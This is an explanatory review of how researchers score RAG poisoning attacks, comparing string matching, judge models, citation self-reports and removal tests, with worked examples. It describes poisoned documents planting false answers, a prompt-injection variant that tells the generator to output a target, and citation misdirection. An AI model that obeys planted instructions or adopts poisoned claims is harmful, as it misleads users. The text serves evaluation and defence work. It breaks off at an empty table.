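# Measuring attack success in retrieval-augmented generation: the model's own citations compared with judged outcomes

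## What it means for a generator to use a poisoned document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Developers use it because a model's training data goes out of date and leaves out private or specialised material, and because an answer written from documents can include citations for the reader to check. But anyone who can add text to the document collection can influence the answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker adds for this purpose. Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that count as successes under a stated rule.

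Researchers use different rules to decide whether a generator has used a poisoned document. Some search the answer for the attacker's false claim. Others have a second language model judge the answer, check which source the answer cites, or remove the poisoned document and generate the answer again. The same answer can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another because the rules measure different events.

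### From the collection to the answer

A RAG system starts with a collection of documents, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files or web pages. Before anyone asks a question, the system usually cuts the documents into passages called chunks and indexes them. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of a RAG system, with chunks of 512 and 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They let neighbouring chunks overlap because a relevant fact may cross the boundary between two chunks.

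A retriever then scores the chunks against the user's question. BM25, a long-established method, scores them by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever converts the question and each chunk into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scores each chunk by how similar its vector is to the question's. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, the "top-k documents". Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares these candidates with the question more closely and drops the weaker ones. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test pipeline for *Can It Reach the Generator?* in which the reranker receives ten candidates and passes on five.

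The generator is the language model that writes the answer. Its prompt contains only standing instructions, the question and the surviving documents.

Readers tend to treat citations as a record of where the answer came from. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) divides citation production into three layers. The retrieval layer limits what an answer can cite. In the generation layer, the most common design has the model write the citation marker as ordinary text along with the answer, while another adds the markers in a second pass over a finished draft. A verification layer may then check whether the cited document supports the sentence. None of these layers ensures that the marker names the document that determined the answer. Without an attack, one model in Guo's tests cited the second retrieved document in 25% of its answers and the first in 6%.

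### What the attacker controls and wants

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out the assumptions behind 13 published attacks. The attacker can insert text into the collection, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page that the system later indexes, but cannot alter the user's question or access the generator's internal parameters. Some attacks also need the retriever's parameters, and some need to know the question in advance. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, allow neither and limit the attacker to a single document.

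In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a question and wants the system to give a chosen false answer, called the target answer. Other attackers want the system to refuse, either on chosen questions or whenever a trigger phrase appears. Deciding which document the generator used is hardest for targeted attacks, because a false answer could have come from more than one source.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) split the attacker's task into two conditions that later studies have kept. The retriever must return the poisoned document, and the document must then lead the generator to the target answer. If either condition fails, the system's answer does not change, but the two failures mean different things for a defender. Pereira and colleagues therefore measure retrieval and generation separately. For retrieval, they record whether a poisoned document is among the top k, its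 rank, and how far its score is above or below that of the best clean document. For generation, they record whether the system gives the manipulated answer, gives the correct one or abstains.

### Four events behind one word

A researcher who writes that a generator "used" a poisoned document may mean that the retriever returned it, that the generator cited it, that the answer endorsed its claim, or that the document caused the answer.

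The system's retrieval log shows whether the retriever returned the poisoned document, and the retrieval success rate is the share of questions for which it did. A log entry does not establish that the false claim was in the prompt, because the system splits the attacker's document into chunks and can discard them when reranking. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared the retrieval score of whole poisoned documents with the score of their best single chunk. For documents made by the PoisonedRAG method and cut into chunks of size 128, the median chunk score was only 0.32 of the document's. They also found that reranking removed many poisoned passages with high retrieval scores.

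Self-reported success counts a trial as a success when the generator cites the poisoned document as its source. The citation appears in the output, so a program can check it by comparing identifiers. The check ignores the content of the answer, so it works equally well whether the answer is true or false.

Endorsement means presenting the target answer as true. Judged success is meant to measure this directly, using a separate language model to classify whether the response adopts the attacker's claim. Text matching detects only whether the response mentions the target answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful when the target answer, or one of a list of paraphrases, appears anywhere in the response. Because a response can mention an answer without endorsing it, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, score the same saved answers with both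 a judge and text matching.

Cause is the hardest of the four to observe because it requires comparing two runs of the system. The poisoned document caused the answer if the answer would have been different without it. In a removal test, the researcher deletes the document from the prompt, leaves the rest in place and generates again. Dahal and Xiong call a target answer "injection-dependent" if it disappears when they remove the poisoned passages. Guo uses a finer measure, the change in the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers when one document is missing. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) criticizes common RAG metrics for scoring relevance and faithfulness without isolating the effect of any one document. It proposes an influence score, which identified the poisoned document as the most influential in 86% of test cases.

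The four events are only loosely related. A document's text can shape the answer only if the document reaches the prompt, so this kind of cause requires retrieval. Endorsement doesn't require retrieval, because a generator can have learned the false claim already. A generator can also cite a document without endorsing it and without the document's text having shaped the answer.

### Five answers about a bridge

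Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The true year is 1932, and the clean documents in the collection support it. An attacker has planted a document that gives the year as 1936. In all five cases below, the poisoned document reaches the prompt together with clean ones.

- Case A: the generator answers 1936 and cites the poisoned document. Without that document it answers 1932.
- Case B: the generator answers 1936 and cites a clean document. Without the poisoned document it answers 1932.
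- Case C: the generator answers 1932 and cites the poisoned document. Removal changes nothing in the date.
- Case D: the generator answers that the bridge opened in 1932 and adds that one page gives 1936 but that better sources contradict it. It cites each page beside its date. Without the poisoned document it answers 1932 and the remark about 1936 disappears.
- Case E: the generator answers 1936 and cites the poisoned document. Without that document it still answers 1936, perhaps because it picked up the wrong year in training.

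| Case | Text matching | Judge | Self-report | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success |
| B | success | success | failure | success |
| C | failure | failure | success | failure |
| D | success | failure | depends on the rule | failure, if a judge labels both answers |
| E | success | success | success | failure |

Only case A gets the same verdict in every column. Its output is identical to the output in case E, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading them. Either answer gives a reader the wrong year, but a researcher who wants to know what the attack achieved has to exclude case E.

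Case E is common enough to distort results. Dahal and Xiong asked a small Llama model 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. With one poisoned passage per question in the collection, 60 answers contained the target. The target also appeared in 17 answers with clean retrieval, and 14 of those 17 questions were among the 60. These counts rely on text matching, so some of the 17 may be mentions like those in case D.

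Case B also has a counterpart in experiments. Guo built attacks meant to produce a false answer that cites a trusted document containing no evidence for it. In trials of one attack on one model, 68% of answers contained the false claim, and 13% both contained it and cited the intended trusted document. In 5%, the answer met both conditions and the attacker's document influenced it more than any other document did, as measured by deletion. Self-report would miss every answer in that 5%. These answers may be the most harmful, since a reader who sees a reputable source beside the false claim has less reason to doubt it.

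Under self-report, case D is a success if any citation of the poisoned document counts, but a failure if only the source given for the final answer counts. The removal test is similarly ambiguous, because it compares labels from before and after removal and the result depends on how the answers are labelled. If a judge labels them, the answer is "1932" both times and the test finds no effect. If text matching is used, "1936" appears in the first answer but not the second, so the test counts the attack as dependent on the poisoned document. Dahal and Xiong's removal figures use text labels. A removal test therefore corrects for case E but keeps any errors the labelling rule makes in case D.

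### Conditional and unconditional rates

Once researchers have settled what counts as a success, they still have to decide which trials to divide by. An unconditional rate divides by all trials. A conditional rate divides only by those in which the retriever returned the poisoned document. Take two invented attacks, each tried on 100 questions:

| Attack | Document retrieved | Successes | Conditional rate | Unconditional rate |
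|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 45 | 45/90 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Y | 40 | 32 | 32/40 = 80% | 32/100 = 32% |

Attack Y is the stronger by the conditional rate and the weaker by the unconditional one. Its document is more persuasive but harder to retrieve. The two rates are connected by a simple product, with R for the retrieval success rate and C for the conditional rate:

unconditional rate = R × C

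For attack X, this is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The product equals the unconditional success rate only if no successes occur when retrieval fails. A rule based only on the answer also counts questions on which the generator gives the target answer without having received the poisoned document. If this happens in a share B of the trials where retrieval fails, the unconditional rate becomes R × C + (1 − R) × B. With B at 10%, attack Y's rate rises from 32% to 38%, and the extra six percentage points come entirely from trials in which the poisoned document was not retrieved.

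Papers use both kinds of rate, often under the same name. Zhang and colleagues divide successes by all targeted questions. Chen and colleagues divide only by trials with successful retrieval, and counting every trial instead reverses the ranking of two attacks in their results. *AgentPoison* (2024), an early study of attacks on the memories and knowledge bases of AI agents, reports separate rates for retrieval, for the target action given retrieval, and for the final harmful effect. The final rate need not be the product of the earlier ones. For one attack on a driving agent, the retrieval rate was 18.5% and the rate of final harm was 37.8%. This is possible because a trial counted as a retrieval success only if every retrieved record was poisoned.

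An operator who wants to know how often an attack would mislead users needs the unconditional rate, since a document that is never retrieved can't mislead anyone. The conditional rate better measures how readily a generator accepts a false document once it is retrieved. However, each attack's conditional rate covers only the questions for which its document was retrieved, so the rates for two attacks may describe different questions. If few attempts pass an early stage, the rate can also rest on very few trials. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, faced this problem in a related setting, where a document plants a false memory that an assistant recalls in a later conversation. In 200 tests aimed at the assistant's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory only 15 times. They therefore tested the later stages separately, using the same number of planted memories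 for each model, and also reported the combined end-to-end rates.

With a reranker in the pipeline there are two candidates for the conditional rate, because a document can pass the retriever and still miss the prompt. The experiments of Yin and colleagues show how much this matters. They attacked product pages in a shopping assistant and counted a success when the product appeared among the generator's three recommendations. Two of their attacks, TAP and CORE-Reason, both use a language model to refine the inserted text. The percentages they report for BM25 retrieval, over 200 queries per attack, correspond to these counts:

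| Trials in the denominator | TAP | CORE-Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 79/200 = 39.5% | 96/200 = 48.0% |
| Page among the retriever's top ten | 79/179 = 44% | 96/182 = 53% |
| Page among the five that reach the generator | 79/81 = 98% | 96/125 = 77% |

CORE-Reason leads in the first two rows and TAP in the third. Once a TAP page is in the prompt it almost always succeeds, but the reranker keeps most TAP pages out. When Yin and colleagues fixed the attacked page among the ten candidates by hand, TAP led by 57.0% to 44.5%. These success rates under forced retrieval differ from conditional rates because they cover all 200 queries, including those on which the altered page would have lost its place. Forced retrieval also keeps the page at a rank it might have lost because of the alteration.

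## Matching the answer against the attacker's target

Searching each answer for the attacker's target answer takes less compute than any other way to score an attack. It needs no second model and always gives the same result on the same text, so other researchers can recompute a published rate from the saved answers. But the search only detects words, so it counts answers that merely mention the target as successes and misses answers that endorse it in other words.

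### How a program decides on a match

The strictest rule, exact match, requires the whole answer to equal the target. Zou and colleagues rejected it for PoisonedRAG because a full sentence such as "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" would not match the target "Sam Altman". They used substring matching instead, which counts a success when the target appears anywhere in the answer. Researchers don't use these names consistently. For example, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) use substring matching in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* but call it exact match.

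A full implementation has three steps. The program first normalises the answer and the target, typically by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and sometimes articles, so that "The Tunnel." and "tunnel" become identical. It then assembles the strings to look for, either the target alone or the target and its aliases. Finally, it searches the normalised answer for these strings and records a hit if it finds any of them.

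If a bridge opened in 1932 and the attacker's target is "1936", string matching counts both "It opened in 1936" and "It opened in 1932, not 1936" as hits, although the second answer rejects the attacker's date. It counts "It opened three years before the war began in 1939" as a miss because "1936" doesn't appear, even though the answer gives the attacker's year.

When the target is short, the result can depend on whether the program matches characters or whole words. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the two CorruptRAG attacks, gives the example of a target "no" and an answer "I do not know". A character search finds "no" inside "not" and "know", so a refusal to answer counts as a successful attack. Whole-word matching removes this error, but "no" would still match "There is no reliable record". *Uncovering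 Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving out yes/no questions, but it does so because several attackers compete on the same question and each needs a different plausible false answer.

Aliases, such as the paraphrase lists in *InceptionRAG*, help the program match answers that give the target in different words. If the list for the target "2" includes "two", the program matches "two seasons", but it also matches "two of the sources disagree". Because aliases can only add matches, a longer list misses fewer real successes but counts more false ones.

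### The check in PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues borrowed substring matching from earlier work on language models and applied it to RAG poisoning. Later papers on such attacks cite their paper, PoisonedRAG, for the rule. Substring matching suited the original experiments well. Zou and colleagues drew 100 closed questions, which have a specific factual answer, from each of three datasets. GPT-4 wrote a false target answer for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the correct answer. They prompted the generator to keep its answer short and to say that it didn't know if the documents held no answer.

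Zou and colleagues then read the answers to a set of questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real Google searches, and judged for themselves whether each answer gave the target. They did this for five generators and two versions of the attack, a black-box one and a white-box one that uses the retriever's parameters. With GPT-4 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions by matching and 92% by human reading. With PaLM 2, it succeeded on 97% by matching and 98% by human reading. Matching gave the higher rate in eight of the ten comparisons, and on average across all ten it was 2.8 percentage points higher than human reading. They concluded that matching was reliable, but noted that nobody had yet developed a perfect metric.

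They also printed two disagreements, one in each direction. In the first, the question was who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, and the target was John Williams. The poisoned document set its claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 answered that Williams wrote the music in an alternate universe but that in our reality the composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber. The program found "John Williams" in the answer and recorded a success. In the second, the question was how many seasons a television series has, and the target was "2". GPT-4 answered that the series has "two seasons", and the program recorded a failure.

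Because errors of these two kinds cancel out, a comparison of overall rates understates how often the program is wrong. Let F be the share of all answers that the program wrongly counts as successes, and D the share that are real successes it misses. Then:

matching rate − human rate = F − D

A difference of one point could come from a single false hit, or from ten false hits and nine misses. Zou and colleagues published the overall rates and a few examples, so the difference gives only the minimum number of errors.

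With GPT-4 and the white-box attack, matching counted 99 successes in 100 questions and the human readers counted 93. Matching must therefore have accepted as successes at least six of the seven attacks that the readers judged to have failed. For Vicuna, a small open model, it accepted at least eight of twelve failed attacks. Matching was very poor at recognising failed attacks, but its overall success rate stayed close to the human one because so few attacks failed.

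### Which answers cause which error

The table collects the main kinds of error. The first three rows come from the papers above and the rest are invented.

| Target | Answer | Program | Human reader | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Williams | Williams in an alternate universe, Lloyd Webber in ours | hit | failure | too high |
| no | I do not know | hit | failure | too high |
| 2 | It has two seasons | miss | success | too low |
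| 1936 | It opened in 1932; the page that gives 1936 is wrong | hit | failure | too high |
| the tunnel | The bridge opened before the tunnel | hit | failure | too high |
| 12 May 1936 | It opened in the spring of 1936 | miss | success | too low |

The fifth row is an answer to the question "Which opened first, the bridge or the tunnel?" When a question names both options, a correct answer in a full sentence often contains the false one as well. The last row is a miss because the test only checks whether the answer contains the target. A target more specific than the answer therefore always fails, even if the answer gives the reader the wrong year.

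Hedged answers are neither clear successes nor clear failures, so researchers have to decide how to count them. Chen and colleagues discuss an answer stating that the CEO of OpenAI is either Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, after separate attackers had planted each name. They count it as a success for both, since each attacker moved the system towards a false answer. That is defensible here, because the correct name is missing. But matching would also count a success for every attacker if an answer listed all the planted names, called the sources unreliable and declined to choose.

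### Later comparisons with human labels

Chen and colleagues, *InceptionRAG*, and Dekel and colleagues all still rely on matching for their main results in 2026, and each also reports a check.

In their CorruptRAG experiments, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers instead of matching them, citing the false hit on "I do not know". To justify the change, they scored six attacks by matching, by judge and by hand on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions from Bing searches. Matching gave a lower rate than the human readers for five of the six attacks, so missed paraphrases outnumbered false hits, contrary to what their example suggests. The gap was widest for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, which scored 58% by matching, 69% by judge and 73% by human reading.

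The one exception was a prompt injection attack, in which the planted document instructs the generator to output the target. It scored 88% under matching and 87% under human labels, probably because a generator following such an instruction copies the target word for word, whereas one misled by a false passage answers in its own words. If so, matching favours attacks that dictate the wording. The ranking of the six attacks was the same under both scorers, but the margins changed. One of the CorruptRAG attacks led prompt injection by one point under matching (89% to 88%) and by five points under human labels (92% to 87%).

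Chen and colleagues compared matching with human scoring for seven attacks on NQ questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the generator. Matching gave a lower success rate than human scoring for four attacks, a higher rate for one and the same rate for two. For the three most successful attacks, matching was five or six percentage points too low. GASLITE, the strongest, scored 88% by matching and 93% by hand. This pattern makes sense if paraphrase is the main source of error, because matching can miss more successes when an attack succeeds more often. The one attack that matching overrated, ContentPoison, ran on only 20 questions. Chen and colleagues report the errors as absolute values, which don't show whether matching was too high or too low.

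For MS MARCO, they added GPT-3.5 as a second check because matching fails on descriptive questions such as "What is DNA?" Their MS MARCO figures therefore show how the two checks perform together, not how matching performs alone. The combined checks gave a higher success rate than human judges did for four attacks and a lower rate for one.

In *InceptionRAG*, matching and human reading gave success rates of 92% and 87% on NQ, 86% and 88% on HotpotQA, and 80% and 80% on MS MARCO. The answers were especially easy to match because the prompt required the form "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and the generator could write at most 100 tokens. A list of aliases would raise the matching rate, which is consistent with the five-point excess on NQ, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aliases. Three judge models scored the same NQ answers at 93%, 92% and 87%, so only one of them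 came closer to the human rate than matching did. *InceptionRAG* also used the presence of the target string as feedback while tuning the attack's wording. Such tuning can exploit any flaw in the matching rule, because it rewards answers that contain the string whether or not they endorse it.

| Study | Questions | Comparisons | Matching minus human labels, in points | Too high / equal / too low |
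|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (PoisonedRAG) | NQ | 10 | −3 to +8 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues (CorruptRAG) | MS MARCO | 6 | −15 to +1 | 1 / 0 / 5 |
| Chen and colleagues (competing attacks) | NQ | 7 | −6 to +5 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| *InceptionRAG* | all three datasets | 3 | −2 to +5 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Matching overstated the attack success rate in 11 of the 26 comparisons, understated it in 12 and equalled it in three. No standard correction could fix a published rate, because whether matching overstates or understates success depends on the generator, the questions and the attack. Even when matching agrees with human readers, it doesn't show whether the generator would have given the target answer without any poison.

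### Long answers and defended systems

Most of these differences are small, but the checks used short answers from systems without a defence, where most of the stronger attacks succeeded. The matching error can be much larger with longer answers or a defence.

The effect of a defence follows from simple arithmetic. Let H be the true success rate, m the share of real successes that the program misses, and f the share of real failures that it accepts. The measured rate M is:

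M = H × (1 − m) + (1 − H) × f

Suppose the program misses 5% of successes and counts 25% of failures as successes (f). In an undefended system with a true rate of 93%, the measured rate is 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.25, or about 90%, which is only three points too low. If a defence brings the true rate down to 20%, the measured rate is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 39%, almost double the true one. The program's error rates are the same, but it now has 80 failures in every hundred trials to misread instead of seven. A validation on an undefended system includes too few failures to give a good estimate of f, which has a large effect on the measured rate once a defence works.

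There is also reason to expect f to rise. Some defences leave the poisoned document in the prompt and have the generator compare the sources. If the generator then explains why it rejects the false claim, it will usually repeat the claim, and matching will count the answer as a success for the attacker even though the defence worked. Long answers also raise f, because they have room to mention competing claims that a five-word answer would leave out. Length makes misses more likely as well. A target such as a year has few possible wordings, but no generator will exactly repeat an opinion or explanation that an attacker wants to plant.

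In a standard generator, documents earlier in the prompt can influence the model's internal representation of later ones. Dekel and colleagues tested a defence that blocks this influence between retrieved documents while still letting the answer draw on all of them. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including TriviaQA, and scored the main experiments both by matching and with a judge model, Phi-3-medium. The figures below are attack success rates for a Llama generator with five retrieved documents, one of them poisoned.

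| Dataset | Undefended, matching | Undefended, judge | Defended, matching | Defended, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 73% | 41% | 46% |
| TriviaQA | 47% | 44% | 20% | 24% |
| NQ | 41% | 53% | 17% | 28% |

The defence helps under both scorers, and Dekel and colleagues report that the relative performance of the defences they compared did not change, but the size of the remaining risk does. On NQ the defence lowers the attack success rate by about 24 points under either scorer, leaving it at 17% by matching and 28% by the judge. That is a 59% cut in successful attacks by matching and a 47% cut by the judge. On TriviaQA the judge gives a lower rate than matching for the undefended system and a higher one for the defended system, so the measured benefit shrinks from 27 points by matching to 20 by the judge. If scoring errors differ between two defences by more than the gap separating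 them, their ranking can change with the scorer.

The accuracy figures suggest that the attack successes that matching missed are among the answers it left unclassified. On NQ without the defence, matching found a correct answer in 33% of answers and the target in 41%, so it found neither in at least 26%. With the defence, that share rose to at least 46%. The judge left fewer answers unclassified, at least 7% without the defence and at least 24% with it. Among the defended answers that matching could not classify, the judge found both correct answers and target answers. Some of the rest are probably wrong answers other than the attacker's target. Dekel and colleagues observe that their defence sometimes leads the generator to replace the target with a different error, taken from a clean document or from its training.

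This comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which scorer is more accurate. It also doesn't test whether the answer endorses the target, because the judge counted an attack as successful whenever the answer included the target. That is the same criterion as matching, with more tolerance for wording. Zhang and colleagues similarly asked their judge whether the response contained the target, regardless of whether either was correct. A judge with these instructions can catch paraphrases that matching misses, but it may still count an answer as a success when it mentions the target and rejects it.

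### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier, which comes from research on natural language inference, is an option between string matching and a general-purpose judge. It is a model, usually much smaller than a generator, that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To score an attack, the researcher turns the question and the target into a statement, such as "The bridge opened in 1936". The trial counts as a success if the classifier's estimated probability that the answer implies this statement is above a chosen threshold. The MIRAGE study reports entailment scores.

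In principle this corrects both false negatives and false positives. "It has two seasons" implies that there are 2 seasons, and "It opened in 1932, not 1936" contradicts the attacker's claim. A fixed classifier also gives repeatable results and takes little compute to run on thousands of answers.

This method has its own difficulties with the cases that matter most. Many such classifiers learned from pairs of short sentences, so researchers often split a long answer into sentences and score them one at a time. Splitting can separate a claim from its retraction. GPT-4's answer about *The Phantom of the Opera* had two sentences, and the first, read alone, attributes the music to John Williams, with only the words "In an alternate universe" to signal that the claim is false. Reported claims are also hard to score. "One page gives the year as 1936" doesn't imply that the bridge opened in 1936,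 but a classifier that relies on shared words may decide that it does. Researchers also have to choose a threshold, and a lower one accepts more mentions while a higher one rejects more paraphrases.

A classifier can also share the weaknesses of the system it scores. One defence tested in *InceptionRAG* uses a small language model to find and drop retrieved passages that contradict the rest. If researchers use the same model to score that defence, a contradiction it misses can both let a false passage into the prompt and distort the answer's score.

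## Asking a judge model whether the attack succeeded

String matching can miss a paraphrase of the attacker's claim, or count an answer as a success when it rejects the claim. A judge model can avoid both errors, but how well it does so depends partly on its instructions, and researchers have written instructions that lead to different verdicts on the same answer.

### Three definitions of success

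In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that plants one document per question and presents the false answer as an update to established knowledge. Their judge, DeepSeek's chat model, receives the question, the target answer and two answers from the attacked system, one from before the poisoning and one from after. The attack counts as successful only if the later answer presents the core false fact as true and the earlier answer does not already match the target. The later answer need not repeat the story around the false fact. The judge must write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

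Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar attack in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*. Their judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reads the question, the correct answer, the target and a single response. It returns ACCEPT or DENY, with an excerpt as evidence and a one-sentence reason. If the response's explanation and final answer conflict, the judge goes by the final answer. The prompt also tells the judge to avoid string-matching errors, such as finding "36" inside "1936", and gives seven worked examples. A trial counts as a success only if the judge returns ACCEPT and the poisoned document was among the five retrieved.

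Dahal and Xiong ask their judge, GPT-4o-mini, for three separate labels: whether the answer endorses the target, whether it is correct and whether it abstains. Each label can also be "uncertain". They don't show the judge which defence produced the answer or whether the collection was poisoned. The judge labels answers from clean and poisoned retrieval separately, so the researchers can compare them afterwards.

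These definitions lead to different results when the generator would have given the target even without the attack, as in case E of the bridge example. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure. Zhao and colleagues count it as a success if the poisoned document was retrieved. Dahal and Xiong record an endorsement in both conditions.

Zhao and colleagues' results show how many trials this could affect. On NQ, their attack succeeded on 82 of 100 questions. Without the attack, the system answered 66 of the 100 correctly, and the attack succeeded on 52 of those (78.8%). The other 30 successes came from the 34 questions that the system already got wrong. Those wrong answers may or may not have matched the attacker's target, so anywhere from none to all of the 30 might fail the test that Lu and colleagues apply.

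### Refusals and hedged answers

| Study | The answer is a refusal | The answer leaves both years open | The system gave the target before poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | failure | no explicit rule | failure |
| Zhao and colleagues | failure | failure | success, if the document was retrieved |
| Dahal and Xiong | not endorsed, and labelled as abstaining | not endorsed or uncertain | endorsed in both conditions |

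Researchers disagree most about how to judge hedged answers. The prompt of Zhao and colleagues includes a worked example in which the response says that one account dates a cable to 1850 and another to 1875, and that it is unclear which is right. The example gives the verdict DENY. *PURPOSE* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit how generators resolve conflicting sources, uses the label BOTH for answers that give the true and the false version, and counts them towards the attack success rate. Either choice is defensible, because the attacker didn't get the particular false answer they wanted, but the user lost a correct answer that the system might otherwise have given. A reader comparing two published rates needs to know which choice each study made.

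All three studies in the table count a refusal as a failed attack. That is correct when the attacker wants a specific false date, but it means that a defence that never answers gets an attack success rate of zero. He's (2026) thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested three layers of defence, in every combination, on questions about British building rules. A poisoned answer counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. Six of the seven combinations met the thesis's threshold for a low success rate. Those that included a check of each answer against its cited evidence did so by refusing 69% to 80% of poisoned questions, and they reduced accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 percentage points. Filtering documents by their origin did not measurably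 reduce accuracy in the configuration tested.

He therefore recommends publishing the refusal share and the clean accuracy beside every attack success rate. For example, if a system refuses 75% of questions and gives the attacker's target answer to 5%, then one in five of the answers it gives is the attacker's.

A judge model can measure the share of refusals only if its labels separate them from other outcomes. Dahal and Xiong use an abstention label for this. Dekel and colleagues removed the "not attempted" option from a judge prompt they borrowed, so refusals and wrong answers get the same label.

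### How closely judges agree with people

Lu and colleagues had three researchers label 100 cases from each of three datasets, using the same information as the judge, and took the majority label as the truth. The table compares the judge's verdicts with these majority labels.

| Dataset | Both say success | Only the judge does | Only the people do | Both say failure | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
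| NQ | 70 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 96% | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 73 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 93% | 0.81 |
| MS MARCO | 52 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 96% | 0.92 |

Raw agreement can mislead when one outcome dominates. On HotpotQA, people counted 75 successes in 100, so a judge that always answered "success" would agree with them 75% of the time without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e, if each rater kept the same overall share of successes but assigned them at random:

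kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On HotpotQA, the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.93. The judge accepted 78 of the 100 cases and the people accepted 75, so by chance they would agree on "success" in 0.78 × 0.75 = 0.585 of cases and on "failure" in 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055. These add up to a chance agreement, p_e, of 0.64, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.81. A judge that always answers "success" would score 0.

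Researchers use sensitivity and specificity to see which way the judge errs, since agreement and kappa don't show this. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. On HotpotQA, sensitivity was 97% (73/75) but specificity was only 80% (20/25), meaning the judge accepted 5 of the 25 failed attacks. On the other two datasets, it accepted 3 of 73 failed attacks.

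Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 randomly chosen judgments by hand and found 98% of them correct, which means three errors. They don't report whether these were false positives or false negatives, so readers can't calculate sensitivity or specificity from the figure. Reviewing judgments is also a weaker check than labelling answers independently if the reviewer sees the verdict and its stated reason first. When they ran the judge again on a 5% sample, it repeated 99.1% of its verdicts, which shows consistency, though the repeated verdicts may include errors.

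Dahal and Xiong audited the judge on a deliberately hard sample of 100 answers. They gave extra weight to answers where the defence had changed the label, answers from one defence that produced long answers, and answers the judge had labelled "uncertain". They then labelled the answers themselves without seeing the condition. Five answers had no attacker's target. Of the other 95, the judge gave a definite yes or no on 69 and agreed with the human label on 64 of those, or 93%. It labelled the remaining 26 "uncertain", which could never match a human label because those were only yes or no. Counting these 26 as disagreements lowers the agreement rate to 64 of 95, or 67%. Neither figure estimates the judge's accuracy over the whole experiment, because the sample was weighted towards hard cases.

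The judge agreed with 93% of the 69 definite labels, for a kappa of 0.74. Lu and colleagues had the same agreement on HotpotQA but a kappa of 0.81. The audit's figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, so one label must have been much more common than the other. The judge did worse on whether answers were correct, agreeing with 50 of 68 definite labels, for a kappa of 0.40.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026), which proposes a defence against poisoning, reports a better result for a judge with the labels ENDORSE, REJECT and UNCLEAR. A majority of three annotators, who didn't know the judge's verdicts, agreed with it on 98 of 100 answers. In the other two, the judge treated a hedged mention as an endorsement. *Cordon-MAS* concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds, but the sample doesn't quite support this. The annotators found no missed successes among the 75 answers labelled REJECT or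 UNCLEAR, but that result is also consistent with a true miss rate of about 4%. When few attacks succeed, successes missed at that rate would outnumber those wrongly counted (2 of the 25 answers labelled ENDORSE), and the reported success rate would be too low.

String matching can agree with human readers as well as a judge model does. In *FAIRP* (2026), a study of poisoned images in RAG systems, people labelled 300 responses as correct or incorrect without knowing how the system had produced them. String matching agreed with their labels on 93.7% of responses (kappa 0.84) and a judge model on 92.0% (0.82), a difference of five responses. A judge may add nothing on this task, which only requires recognising a correct answer and is simpler than telling whether a response endorses a claim or just mentions it.

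### The same answers under two scorers

Dahal and Xiong show most clearly that the choice of scorer can change a conclusion about defences. They scored the same saved answers by matching and with a judge model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had generated the answers to 100 questions from each dataset.

The experiment compared an undefended system with three defences. KeywordAgg has the generator answer from each passage separately, then combines the keywords of those answers. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and has the generator resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. The third defence adds a single instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. All three were adapted to a common test system, so the results don't rank the original published versions. The table lists the judge's endorsements first, followed by its uncertain labels in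 brackets.

| Questions and poisoned passages per question | Scorer | No defence | KeywordAgg | Caution instruction | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
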